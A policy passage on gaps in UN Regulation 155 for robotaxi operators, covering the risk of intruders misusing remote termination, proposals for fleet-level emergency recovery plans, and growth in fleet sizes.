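Regulation 155 also leaves a gap around the operators of driverless taxis. British officials pointed out in April 2026 that it makes manufacturers manage the risks from their suppliers, but an operator is a customer, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026). An operator under attack could send cars unauthorised requests. The new driving rules permit remote termination, which disables a car's automated driving until someone lifts the order, and an intruder in the operator's system might use it to stop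 every car within reach. Britain has proposed additions to the regulation's threat list, and the responsible task force still had remote operation on its agenda in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

In October 2026, the European Commission proposed that the rules on automated driving include an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures. Britain suggested possible requirements for how cars behave when expected remote support doesn't arrive. GlobalAutoRegs summarises both ideas. The working group has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts. A plan would be a useful start, but a company could write one without testing it on more than a few cars.

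Robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 cars, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by The Korea Herald. If they only double every year, there will be about 64,000 by the time the drafts are due. European governments could act before then. The EU's existing approval rule for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, leaves member states free to regulate how safely these vehicles operate on their roads, so a country could make a fleet-wide recovery drill a condition of its operating permits.
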